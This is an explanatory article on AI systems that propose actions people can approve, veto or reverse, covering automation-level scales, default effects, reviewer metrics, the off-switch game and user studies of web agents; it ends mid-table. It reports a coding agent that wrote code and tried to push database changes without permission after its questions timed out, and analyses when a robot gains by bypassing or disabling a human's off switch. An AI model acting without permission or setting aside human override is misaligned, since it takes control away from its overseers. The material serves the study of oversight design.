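# AI that proposes a default action and leaves people the power to override it

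## What does it mean for an AI to propose and a person to keep the override?

Some AI systems choose an action, show it to a person along with some of their reasoning, and let the person override it by rejecting, changing or reversing it. A coding agent does this when it asks permission to run a command, and so does an email program when it fills in a reply. How useful the power to override is in practice depends on details that the common phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify.

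Suppose an AI assistant handles a small company's bills. It has read a $4,800 invoice from the company's printing firm, matched it to an order and prepared a bank transfer. The invoice gives a new account number. The firm may have changed banks, or the invoice may be forged. A clerk who looks at the invoice can phone the firm to find out. Designs differ in how much the assistant does before she looks and in what happens if she never does.

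People usually describe those differences with a ten-level scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced it for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it for automation in general. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and from level 4 upwards it chooses one.

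| Level | What the system does | The printer's invoice | If the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | The assistant recommends paying; the clerk makes the transfer herself | The invoice stays unpaid |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The clerk presses "approve" and the assistant sends the money | The invoice stays unpaid |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The money goes at three o'clock unless the clerk cancels | The money goes |
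| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The clerk gets a notice of the payment | The money has already gone |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The assistant pays and need not tell anyone | The money has already gone |

Levels 8 and 9 differ from level 7 only in what the clerk learns afterwards. At level 8 the system informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 it informs her only if it decides to.

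The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because silence then counts as approval. A level 5 system acts only if a person approves, which human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) call management by consent. A level 6 system acts unless a person stops it, which they call management by exception. The second term is older than computers. Frederick Taylor, the early theorist of factory management, wanted managers to read only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions. The clerk at level 6 has no such assistant, so she has to find the exception herself before three o'clock.

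Levels 7 to 10 are full automation, in the sense that no person can intervene before the system's action takes effect. A person may still be able to override the system by reversing the action afterward, for example if the bank will recall a transfer. But then the clerk has to notice the mistake and undo it, and some effects, such as a deleted database or a night in jail, can't be undone.

### The parts of the arrangement

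An interface of this kind has four parts. The first is the proposal, the action the system has selected and put before a person, such as paying a certain sum to a certain account today. The second is the reasons shown with the proposal. A simple tool may show a single line noting that the invoice matches an order, while an agent that has worked through many steps usually shows a trace, a record of those steps and the reasons the agent stated for them. The third is the rule for silence, which determines what happens if the person does nothing. The fourth is the means of override, whatever the person can actually use to reject the payment, correct it or get it back.

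The ways a person can override an agent vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work throughout. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent but may have to ask for changes by message. An approver is involved only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer can read the logs but can intervene only with an emergency switch that stops all activity. That switch would work poorly for the invoice, because a clerk with doubts about one account number would have to halt every other payment too.

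Feng and colleagues also argue that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's abilities. Designers can require a very capable model to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. So an assistant that handles invoices is at level 7 because somebody chose that level, not just because it rarely makes mistakes.

### Two senses of "default"

A default is the option that takes effect, or stays selected, if the person changes nothing. Taking effect and staying selected are very different, but people use the word "default" for both.

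A preselected option is an answer the system has filled in but the user still has to confirm. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent preparing a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm, instead of asking what kind of report would be useful. If the user refuses, it offers other formats, and if the user doesn't reply, it doesn't write the report.

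An action on silence goes ahead unless somebody objects. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, has worked this way. According to *Interactive Planning*, a page of the product's documentation, Devin draws up a plan, often with citations to the code that the user can inspect, and then waits thirty seconds for feedback before it proceeds. A button labelled "Wait for my approval" removes the countdown, which moves the same agent from level 6 to level 5. Thirty seconds is long enough to notice a plan but probably too short to check it, unless it is very short. The scale does not distinguish a veto window of thirty seconds from one of thirty days.

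Whether silence counts as approval can also vary from task to task. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced a version of the agent that waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise goes ahead, taking comments as it works. Whether it waits depends on its own estimate of its confidence, so it will carry out a wrong plan without pausing if its confidence is high.

Someone who misreads the rule can get the opposite of what they wanted. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, filed a bug report titled *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code without permission*. The user had left the agent's questions unanswered in planning mode and expected it to wait. When the questions timed out, the agent started to build the plan and tried to push changes to a database.

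If the clerk is absent, an assistant that needs approval pays the invoice late, while one that acts unless stopped sends money to an unchecked account. Neither rule is safer in every setting. For example, a system that shuts a valve when pressure climbs should not wait for approval. Designers can also combine the two kinds of default, as on a payment screen that fills in the new account number and starts a countdown.

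### Prediction, recommendation and rule

A proposal includes a recommendation as well as a prediction. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the economist Alex Albright's spectrum of four decision-making environments. In the first, people decide without an algorithm. In the second, an algorithm gives them a prediction, such as a risk score. The third adds a recommendation, and in the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

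Kentucky's bail courts moved along this spectrum in 2011. Judges already saw whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for the low and moderate groups, but left the decision with the judge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used this change to study the effect of a recommendation separately from that of the risk score.

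What a recommendation adds is a judgement about costs, which a little arithmetic on the invoice makes plain. Suppose software puts the probability *p* that the invoice is a forgery at 5 percent. That is a prediction, and it does not yet tell the clerk what to do. Let *L* be the loss from paying a forged invoice and *D* the cost of holding up a genuine one. Paying has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Paying is therefore cheaper whenever

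*p* < *D* / (*L* + *D*).

With *L* at $4,800 and *D* at $100, the threshold is about 2 percent. The prediction is 5 percent, so the software should recommend holding the invoice. If the printer charges $1,200 for late payment, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and with the same prediction the recommendation becomes "pay". A clerk who sees only the word "pay" cannot tell whether she disagrees with the probability or with the costs that somebody chose in advance.

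A binding rule gives a person no say in individual cases. If a rule pays every invoice under $500 that matches an order, she might get the rule changed, but she cannot override a payment before it happens.

Unlike the ten-level scale, Albright's spectrum doesn't specify who carries out the action. A bail recommendation is at level 4 because nothing happens until the judge makes an order. AI agents mostly work at level 5 and above, where the system that recommends an action, such as a payment, can also carry it out.

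### Names for what goes wrong, and how to count it

Automation bias is following an automated cue instead of checking the available evidence. The clerk shows it if she approves the transfer without checking last month's invoice, which is in the folder beside her and shows the old account number. Researchers also use the term when a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with many requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for users of its coding agent who have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Approval fatigue and excessive trust in the AI can each occur without the other. A clerk who gets one proposal a month is unlikely to tire of them but may still trust them too much. One remedy for approval fatigue is an automated reviewer, a second AI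 model that allows or blocks another model's proposals so that the person doesn't have to make most of the decisions. Anthropic made such a reviewer the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Three measures describe how well a person reviews an AI's proposals. The approval rate is the share of all proposals, good and bad, that the reviewer accepts. It is the easiest to collect and the least informative. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The third is wrongful overrides, in which the reviewer rejects a proposal that was right.

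Suppose the assistant proposes 200 payments in a month and ten of them are wrong. One clerk rejects exactly those ten. Her approval rate is 95 percent, her catch rate is 100 percent, and she has made no wrongful overrides. Another clerk rejects ten good payments and lets all the bad ones through. His approval rate is also 95 percent, with a catch rate of zero and ten wrongful overrides. In general, if *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects, then

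approval rate = 1 − *b* × *c* − (1 − *b*) × *w*.

When *b* is small, *c* hardly changes the total. If one proposal in a hundred is bad and the reviewer never rejects a good one, the approval rate is 99% if the reviewer catches every bad proposal and 100% if they catch none. A high approval rate may mean that people have stopped reading, or just that the system is usually right. Someone has to know which proposals were bad to tell the difference.

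### Objections to the scale

The ten levels form a single scale, on which every gain in automation appears to reduce human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this is a false choice and puts control and automation on separate axes. An airbag has much automation and no room for control, playing the piano involves much control and no automation, and a surgical robot that lets a surgeon cut more precisely scores high on both. The invoice assistant supports his point. If it also looked up every account the printer had ever used, and let the clerk hold this one payment while the rest went through, it would do more of the work and she would have more control, but it would still be at level 5. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan's own surprise, in 2000, at how seriously people had taken the levels.

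In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning make a different criticism, that the levels predict little about how people perform in complex work. Most of the supporting experiments used students on laboratory tasks. In the handful that used other participants, including airline pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, they found little sign that the level of automation consistently affected performance or workload. They also point to several airlines that wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit a single scale of levels.

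The 2000 restatement by Parasuraman and colleagues already included part of this. It separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an assistant might need approval to make a payment but not to read the mail. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends that model and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can address some of the doubts about its use in design.

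The critics' case against the levels as a predictive theory looks strong for complex work, but the levels have held up better as a description. Even Jamieson and Skraaning grant that they are intuitive and that the evidence supports using them to make predictions about simple work settings. People who have to classify systems keep returning to such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) follows them from the undersea scale through the levels of driving automation to AI agents. It then adopts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues to sort agents by risk, with stricter governance for the more autonomous ones. The ten levels work best when applied to one action at a time, because they then make clear who must act. The clerk must act to send the money at level 5 and to stop it at level 6.

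## What does the power to override add to oversight?

The power to override lets a person use what she knows to change what an AI system does. This helps a great deal if she can tell which proposals are bad, but it can do harm if she can't. A small game between a human and a robot gives a way to quantify these effects.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot would have a reason to disable its own off switch. In their game, the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

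The action is worth *U* to the human, and *U* may be negative. Switching off is worth zero. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*, while she knows *U* exactly.

A robot that decides alone has to make one choice for all the cases it can't tell apart. It acts if the action's average value, E[*U*], is positive and switches itself off otherwise, so its average result is max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits, the human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the average result is E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never lower, because the human picks the better outcome in each case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average.

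Suppose *U* is +10 with a probability of 80 percent and −30 with a probability of 20 percent. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the veto adds 6. If the robot already knew that *U* was +10, the veto would add nothing.

Suppose the human checks only a quarter of the proposals. If the unchecked ones go ahead, the value of the veto falls to a quarter of 6, which is 1.5. If they lapse instead, the whole arrangement is worth a quarter of 8, which is 2, the same as if the robot had acted alone.

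### When the person makes mistakes

The human in this version of the game is never wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where that would be a bad assumption: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also model a fallible human, who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where *β* measures how error-prone she is. When *β* is close to zero she is almost always right. As *β* grows she makes more mistakes, though costly ones stay rarer than cheap ones. In the example above, waiting earns about 5.6 when *β* is 10 and about 1.6 when *β* is 100. The robot earns 2 by acting alone, so at *β* = 100 it does better without her.

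Later papers generalised the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a fallible human will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

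Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers should not simply make their systems as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot defer more and achieve less, and the loss is steeper when it has many actions to choose from.

### What one review is worth

The game leaves out two costs: the reviewer's time, and the good proposals she rejects by mistake. As in the approval-rate formula, *c* is the catch rate and *w* the share of good proposals that she rejects. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are bad (*b* in that formula), *L* the loss that each catch avoids, *G* the gain that each wrongful override forgoes, and *k* the cost of one review. Compared with letting everything through, review gains on average

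*p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *G* − *k*

per proposal. The off-switch example is the case with *c* = 1 and no costs, where the formula gives 0.2 × 30 = 6.

Suppose a fairly good reviewer catches 90 percent of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones. A bad proposal costs $30, a good one brings in $10, and each review costs 50 cents, about a minute of a clerk's time at $30 an hour.

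| Share of bad proposals | Losses avoided | Gains forgone | Cost of review | Net gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $5.40 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| 2 percent | $0.54 | $0.49 | $0.50 | −$0.45 |

The same reviewer doing the same work adds $4.50 per proposal when the system is often wrong and loses 45 cents when it is usually right. When 2 percent of proposals are wrong, even a reviewer who caught every bad one would lose 39 cents per proposal, because the reviewer's time and wrongful overrides cost more than the errors would.

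Larger stakes reverse the result. With 2 percent of proposals bad, review breaks even when *L* reaches $55. If the loss is the $4,800 on the forged invoice, each review gains about $85 on average. So it can make sense to have a person check a very reliable system if its rare mistakes are expensive enough. The catch rate matters as much as the stakes, though, and the 90 percent used here is an assumption. People who approve the actions of real agents may catch far fewer bad proposals.

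### When the system has information the person lacks

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a system that always waits for the person's decision can then do worse than one that sometimes acts without waiting, even if the person is perfectly rational.

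One example is an assistant that deletes files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The deletion code is written for one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
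| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing whether it has old or new code. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code immediately, since old code can at worst fail harmlessly.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could pick the right answer in all four cases and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the system can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. This is a good argument for showing people the relevant facts along with a proposal. But in some of their examples, giving the person more information, but not all of it, makes it optimal for the system to defer to her less often.

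In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) adds a penalty for asking the human. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hidden fault, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and she would say yes. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and she would approve anyway, so the robot goes ahead with a grasp that will probably bring down the stack.

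The problem disappears if the robot asks only when it has found a danger and the operator knows this. The operator then stops the grasp as soon as the robot asks. Requests from a system that asks permission for every step can't give this warning, because they look the same whether or not something is wrong.

### Double-counting and the case for full automation

A person and an AI system that know different things should be able to make better decisions together than either would alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some information of her own, receives the AI's recommendation and then decides. If she combines the two correctly, the recommendation never makes her decisions worse. She also adds value as long as she knows something the AI doesn't, so full automation is never the better choice, however good the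 AI gets.

A doctor who can override an AI may become overconfident if she counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of true cases and 1 percent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 percent, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent. But if the AI used the same X-ray as the doctor, its agreement may add almost nothing. If so, a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will be about 83 percent sure when she should be close to 6.5 percent sure.

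Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as *λ*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They measure the quality of information as precision, which is the inverse of its variance. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, *τ*_H that of the person's own information and *τ*_A that of the AI's. If the person double-counts, the AI alone makes smaller errors than the person with the AI once *τ*_A exceeds

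[*τ*_H − 2*λτ*₀ + √((*τ*_H − 2*λτ*₀)² + 8*λτ*_H(*τ*₀ + *τ*_H))] / 4*λ*.

When *τ*₀ and *τ*_H are both 1 and the person already has 45 percent of the AI's information, the threshold is about 1.55, so the AI must be about 55 percent more precise than she is before it does better alone. With an overlap of 67 percent, the threshold falls to 1.10. At that overlap, advice from an AI with a precision below 0.68 also makes her decisions worse than if she had never seen it. Above 75 percent, the two together are never the best option, and whichever is more precise should decide alone.

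Amin and colleagues conclude that AI will eventually pass the threshold if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Training, or an interface that separates new information from what the person already has, would raise the threshold. The result is theoretical, and they leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work, so no one can yet say which systems are past the threshold. The result also concerns someone who forms her own estimate after hearing the AI's, like a judge with a risk score. A clerk who can only approve or reject a payment has less room to use what she knows, but she can make the same mistake. She might recognise the printing firm's order and treat the assistant's confidence as a second confirmation, even though it is based on the same order.

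### Partial checking in a simulated market

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates how much people lose if they override an AI only some of the time. In the simulation, an AI shopping agent chooses among six sellers for consumers. The agent has biases measured in real language models, such as a preference for products at the top of a list. The platform controls the ranking, and the sellers bid for position and adjust their product descriptions. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers each learn by trial and error what is profitable, and end up exploiting the agent's biases. Consumers' surplus, the quality of what they get minus its price, is 37.1 percent lower than in a fair market.

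Affonso then let consumers ignore the agent with a fixed probability and choose the best product themselves.

| Recommendations that consumers override | Loss to consumers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 33.7 percent |
| 20 percent | 29.7 percent |
| 30 percent | 24.5 percent |
| 40 percent | 19.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 15.1 percent |

Affonso suggests that an override rate of 10 to 20 percent might be realistic, which would remove only 9 to 20 percent of the harm. The simulated consumers override at random, while real ones would presumably do it more often when a recommendation looked bad. But the simulated consumers also always find the highest-quality product when they override, which is optimistic. Removing the agent's biases worked better than any of these override rates and eliminated the loss.

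### Steering an agent towards success

In the off-switch game, a person can only allow or stop an action. Most real interfaces also let her choose a different action, which makes an override more valuable because she avoids the bad result and also gets a good one.

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a browser extension that acts unless the user stops it. The agent highlights and explains its next step, and the user has five seconds to object. The user can also pause the agent, take some steps herself and hand control back. Three of the researchers served as users on 27 web tasks.

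| Who did the task | Success with GPT-4o | Success with Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 48 percent | 4 percent |
| Agent and person | 95 percent | 81 percent |
| Person alone | 89 percent | 89 percent |

With the stronger model, the person took 15.2 percent of the steps, about one per task, compared with ten when working alone. The pair was much more accurate than the agent alone, but it beat the person alone by fewer than two tasks out of 27, and the users had built the tool. This is weak evidence that the pair is more accurate than a person, though the saving in effort is clearer. With the weaker model, the person took nearly half the steps and the pair still did worse than a person alone, so the power to override did not fully make up for a bad agent.

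In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with simulated users. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype that shows its plan for approval, can ask for help midway and lets the user take over the browser. Working alone, it completed 30.3 percent of 162 tasks from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. With a simulated user running on a stronger model, it completed 42.6 percent. With a simulated user that ran on the same model as the agent but had notes on how a human had solved the task, it completed 51.9 percent.

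In this test, then, a simulated user who knew something about the task helped more than a smarter one. After planning, the agent needed little attention from the user with notes, asking for help in only 10 percent of tasks. But in 18 percent of tasks the agent had no final answer and the simulated user supplied one, so part of the improvement comes from the user doing the work. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound because real users can step in whenever they like, but real users can also stop paying attention, which these simulated users did not do.

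The agents in both studies ran on models from 2024. Better agents fail less often, so a person has less to fix, as the review formula implies.

### Knowledge that people never wrote down

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch would be useful even if a robot understood a person's goals perfectly, because the person may know a crucial fact that the robot doesn't. In practice, people also often fail to state their preferences. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) used CowPilot to record 400 sessions in which 20 people worked with a web agent on ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing. Some people stepped in because the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop, and others because they hadn't said what they wanted. For example, people who asked for toothpaste might not mention a brand until they saw the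 agent heading for the wrong one.

Mozannar and colleagues saw the same thing in a study with 12 real users. Seven edited the agent's plan before it started, usually to add their own preferences. One had to correct the agent when it looked up aquarium prices assuming that the user lived outside Washington State. A more capable model would avoid some of these errors, but it can't look up a preference that nobody has recorded. Letting people add their preferences will therefore probably stay useful for longer than letting them correct clumsy clicks.

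### Corrections as feedback

The system can also learn from an override what the person wants. In Tong's model, overrides are the main way the robot learns what the operator values, and it gets no overrides when it acts without asking. Magentic-UI has a simple version of this, in which the user can have a language model turn the whole record of a finished task, including her messages, into a plan for next time. Mozannar and colleagues did not test whether the saved plans help.

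Guo and colleagues tested one way to use corrections. They trained models on their recorded sessions to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene, then built an agent that asks for input only when such a model predicts an intervention. On questions about effort, control and fit with their preferences, sixteen people rated this agent 36.8 percent higher on average than users had rated the original.

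This evidence is encouraging but limited. Twelve of the sixteen people had never used the original agent, and the ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the new agent lets more mistakes through. The best model for predicting when users would step in was correct on 85.3 percent of steps. A rule that always predicts no intervention gets the same score, though the model does identify some interventions. An agent that relies on such predictions will sometimes go ahead when the user would have wanted to stop it.

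Approvals are also feedback, and a system can learn the wrong lesson from them. If a clerk approves a forged invoice without reading it, the assistant gets the same signal as if she had phoned the printing firm and confirmed the account.

### A record of who decided

A system that people can override can also keep a log of who did what. Guo and colleagues recorded 2,748 steps by agents and 1,476 by people, marking each with who took it, the time and a snapshot of the page. With a log like this, people can trace a mistaken purchase to the click that caused it. The researchers also found from the log that people differ widely in how they supervise. Some took over late and kept control, some stepped in briefly and handed control back, and one group never stepped in.

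The log is much less informative about why nobody objected. CowPilot carries out a step if the user doesn't intervene within five seconds, so the entry looks the same whether the user read the step and agreed or was out of the room. Requiring a click would show that someone was there, but not that they had checked the step. The researchers used the log to study behaviour and did not test whether keeping one leads to better decisions.

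## Why do people accept a proposal without checking it?

A person who approves a proposal without reading it may be saving effort, trusting whoever built the system, avoiding blame or acting out of habit. She may also have judged, sensibly, that checking isn't worth her time. The approval log looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A simpler rejection form helps a clerk who finds it tedious to hold a payment, but not one who worries how her manager will react if she holds a payment the assistant recommended.

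### How strong defaults are

Much of the evidence comes from research on defaults outside AI. For example, more people agree to donate their organs or pay into a pension if that is the default. In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies and found that defaults shifted outcomes by 0.68 standard deviations on average (*d* = 0.68), according to *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024). If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts about 75 percent of the people who had the default above the average of those who didn't.

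The true average is probably smaller, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. In 2022 Maier and colleagues reanalysed a broader collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. They argued that no evidence of an average effect remained after correcting for this publication bias. But that collection mixed defaults with reminders, labels and other nudges, so its average is only weak evidence about the effect of defaults alone.

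Defaults can also backfire. Roth and colleagues describe a study in which patients were less likely to turn up for a repeat colonoscopy when the clinic had booked the appointment by default. The patients may have seen the date as the clinic's plan, to be kept only if they were free. In another study, parents were less willing to let their sons have a hypothetical HPV vaccination at school when the researchers described it as the default, perhaps because refusing was a way to object to a mandate. In both cases, people who accepted the default still faced something unpleasant. Accepting an AI's proposal usually ends the person's work, so AI defaults probably backfire in this way less often.

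### Effort and endorsement

A default saves people the effort of choosing something else, and it looks like a recommendation from whoever set it. Two online experiments by Roth and colleagues come close to separating these two reasons for accepting a default. In each of 100 rounds, people chose between two options, and the experimenters had marked one as the recommended default. The recommended option switched sides at random, so people could tell the options apart only by the mark.

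In the first experiment, with 180 people, either choice took one click, so accepting the default saved no effort. Just over 70 percent still accepted it at the start, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had ignored the recommendation. In the second, with 165 people, the computer had already selected the recommended option, and 90 percent accepted it at the start. The recommendation alone therefore added about 20 percentage points, and preselecting the option added perhaps another 20. The second figure is rough because it comes from comparing two separate experiments.

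Most AI proposals take much less effort to override than to check. A clerk can reject a payment to a printing firm with one click, but she has to phone the firm to find out whether she should. Making the "reject" button as prominent as "approve" makes overriding easier but doesn't reduce the work of checking.

### Habit and experience

After each round, the participants saw how many points both options would have given them. For some, the default always gave slightly more, and they accepted it 88 or 89 percent of the time. For others, it worked like insurance, giving one point less than the alternative in 90 percent of rounds and ten points more in the rest. It still gave a tenth of a point more on average, but these people accepted it only 36 percent of the time in the first experiment and 33 percent in the second. When the default was preselected, acceptance fell from 90 percent at the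 start to 38 percent by the third round.

Roth and colleagues explain this by assuming that people rely on a few past cases. If a loss occurs in one case out of ten, a random sample of five cases will contain no loss 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and the insurance will then look like a waste.

Checking an AI's proposals is similar, because it usually wastes a little effort and occasionally prevents a serious error. If people learn about checking in the same way, many will give it up even where it is worth the effort on average. The experiments didn't test this, but it would explain how a clerk who began by reading every invoice could end up reading none.

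Habit seems to matter as well. People who accepted the default in the first two rounds were more likely to accept it in the last twenty, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.27 in the two experiments. Roth and colleagues think that people bring expectations from defaults they have seen elsewhere. People dropped those expectations quickly here because every choice brought immediate feedback. The clerk might not hear about a forged invoice for weeks, so a habit of approving could last much longer.

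### When not checking is reasonable

People sometimes do better by accepting a default without checking it. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compares language models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. Players pick one of several baskets of prizes. They know what each kind of prize is worth, but the numbers of each kind in a basket are hidden, and players lose points for uncovering them. In half the rounds, the game offers a default, the basket with the most prizes overall, which players can accept without uncovering anything.

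People chose that basket 51 percent of the time when it wasn't the default and 88 percent of the time when it was. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people accepted the default equally often whether or not it was the best basket, as one would expect if they accepted it without looking. But the default raised their average score from 161 points to 175. Random play earns 150 and perfect play about 184. Accepting the default without looking was sensible, because it was usually a good basket and looking lowered their score. People also accepted worse advice less often. When the game suggested one of six baskets at random before they chose, they took it only 35 percent of the time.

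The better a system's proposals are, the less people gain by checking them. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which the resulting drop in checking can make the final decisions worse. A person can either follow the machine or spend effort *C* to find the right answer for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she checks only if the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than *C*.

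Suppose *C* is 0.2 and all the machine's recommendations are equally reliable. If the machine is wrong 25 percent of the time, she checks everything and always decides correctly. If it improves and is wrong only 15 percent of the time, she stops checking, so 15 percent of her decisions are wrong. She is still better off, because she now gets 0.85 per decision instead of 1 − 0.2 = 0.80, but her employer is worse off if it cares only about accuracy.

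Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. They had to decide whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Each recruiter received advice from one of three AIs or no advice. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it, and earned a bonus for correct decisions. The table shows estimates for the last 32 applications, after adjusting for differences between recruiters.

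| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72 percent |
| 75 percent | 53 percent | 30 seconds | 75 percent |
| 85 percent | 74 percent | 19 seconds | 74 percent |
| Over 99 percent | 85 percent | 19 seconds | 85 percent |

Recruiters with the 85 percent AI followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent AI. The time difference was statistically significant, but the number of clicks, another measure of effort, did not differ reliably. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so it seems that the weaker AI made people look harder, not that the better one made them put in less effort.

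The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, but that result was borderline (*p* ≈ 0.05).

The results also conflict with the model's assumption that checking reveals the right answer. Recruiters working alone were right only 72 percent of the time. Those with an AI that was 85 percent accurate scored about 11 points lower, on average, than if they had accepted everything it recommended. Compared with the others, more experienced recruiters did better with the weaker AI but gained less from the near-perfect one, probably because they were more willing to trust their own judgement over its advice.

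Time pressure can't explain much of this. Dell'Acqua paid recruiters for an hour to review 44 applications, which take 22 minutes even at 30 seconds each, although the recruiters may have wanted to finish early. In the second experiment by Roth and colleagues, the "Next" button didn't work for the first two seconds of each round, so keeping the preselected option saved little time, yet 90 percent of people kept it at first. But none of these studies varied the deadline, and a 30-second countdown like the one in the coding agent Devin could have a much larger effect.

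### When a mistake costs more because it went against advice

A person may also accept a proposal that she has considered and thinks is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) explain how in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. She loses *c*_I if she plays safe when the outcome would have been good, and *c*_II if she takes the risk and the outcome is bad. For the clerk in the invoice example, *c*_I is *D*, the cost of holding a genuine invoice, and *c*_II is *L*, the cost of paying a forged one.

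As in that example, she should take the risk when the probability *p* of a bad outcome is low enough, that is, when

*p* ≤ *c*_I / (*c*_I + *c*_II).

With *c*_I = 1 and *c*_II = 4, the threshold is 0.20. Now suppose that the system recommends the safe action, and that she suffers an extra cost Δ if she takes the risk anyway and it goes badly. The threshold becomes

*c*_I / (*c*_I + *c*_II + Δ).

An extra cost of 5 lowers it to 0.10. Someone who puts the chance of a bad outcome at 0.15 will then change her decision:

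| | Expected cost of the risky action | Expected cost of the safe action | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
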